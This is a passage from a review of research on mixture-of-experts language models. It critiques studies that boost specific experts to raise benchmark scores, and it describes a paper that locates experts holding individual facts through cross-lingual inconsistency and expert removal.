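When Do and colleagues boosted a single maths expert, as mentioned earlier, the gains ranged from 3% to 45%. In a larger test on four models, they boosted about 1% of the experts for each of four subjects. They chose the experts using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where average accuracy rose by 4.8 to 27.1 percentage points.

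Testing on new questions meets the first condition, but some of the large gains probably have little to do with the subject. On MMLU-Pro chemistry, steering raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 50.2% to 79.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and a rival method that boosts experts linked to reasoning raised it to 78.0%. Three such different changes are unlikely to have supplied the same missing chemistry knowledge. They may all have fixed a more general problem, such as answers that ran too long or came in the wrong format.

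The tuning results for gpt-oss-20b on biology support the same conclusion. The unmodified model's accuracy was 76.4%. Boosting the weights of 20 biology experts fivefold raised this to 78.7%, but multiplying them by 0.1, which should have weakened the experts, also raised it slightly, to 77.0%. Boosting only the top 5 or 10 experts, which should have been the most specialised, lowered accuracy to about 73%.

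The paper also describes its GPQA tests as covering "non-target domains", but they use new questions on the same subjects. Boosting the biology experts during a physics exam, or other equally active experts during a biology exam, would better test whether the gains depend on biology. Bandarkar and colleagues' steering of maths experts in other languages also lacks comparable controls.

### Experts tied to single facts

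Controls of this kind are easier to build for individual facts than for whole subjects. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts that hold an answer by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. The researchers removed the experts identified for a question and asked it again. For comparison, they separately removed random experts and experts identified for a different question.

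Removing experts identified for a different question did only 2–3% more damage than removing random ones, while removing those identified for the question being asked did far more, so the method had not just picked out experts that every question needs. In GLM-4.5-Air, removing the experts identified for a fact left the model unable to give the correct answer in any language for 69 of 381 questions (18%). For most of the others, it could still answer correctly in at least one language, so a fact may be stored in several places, or the method may have found only some of the experts involved.
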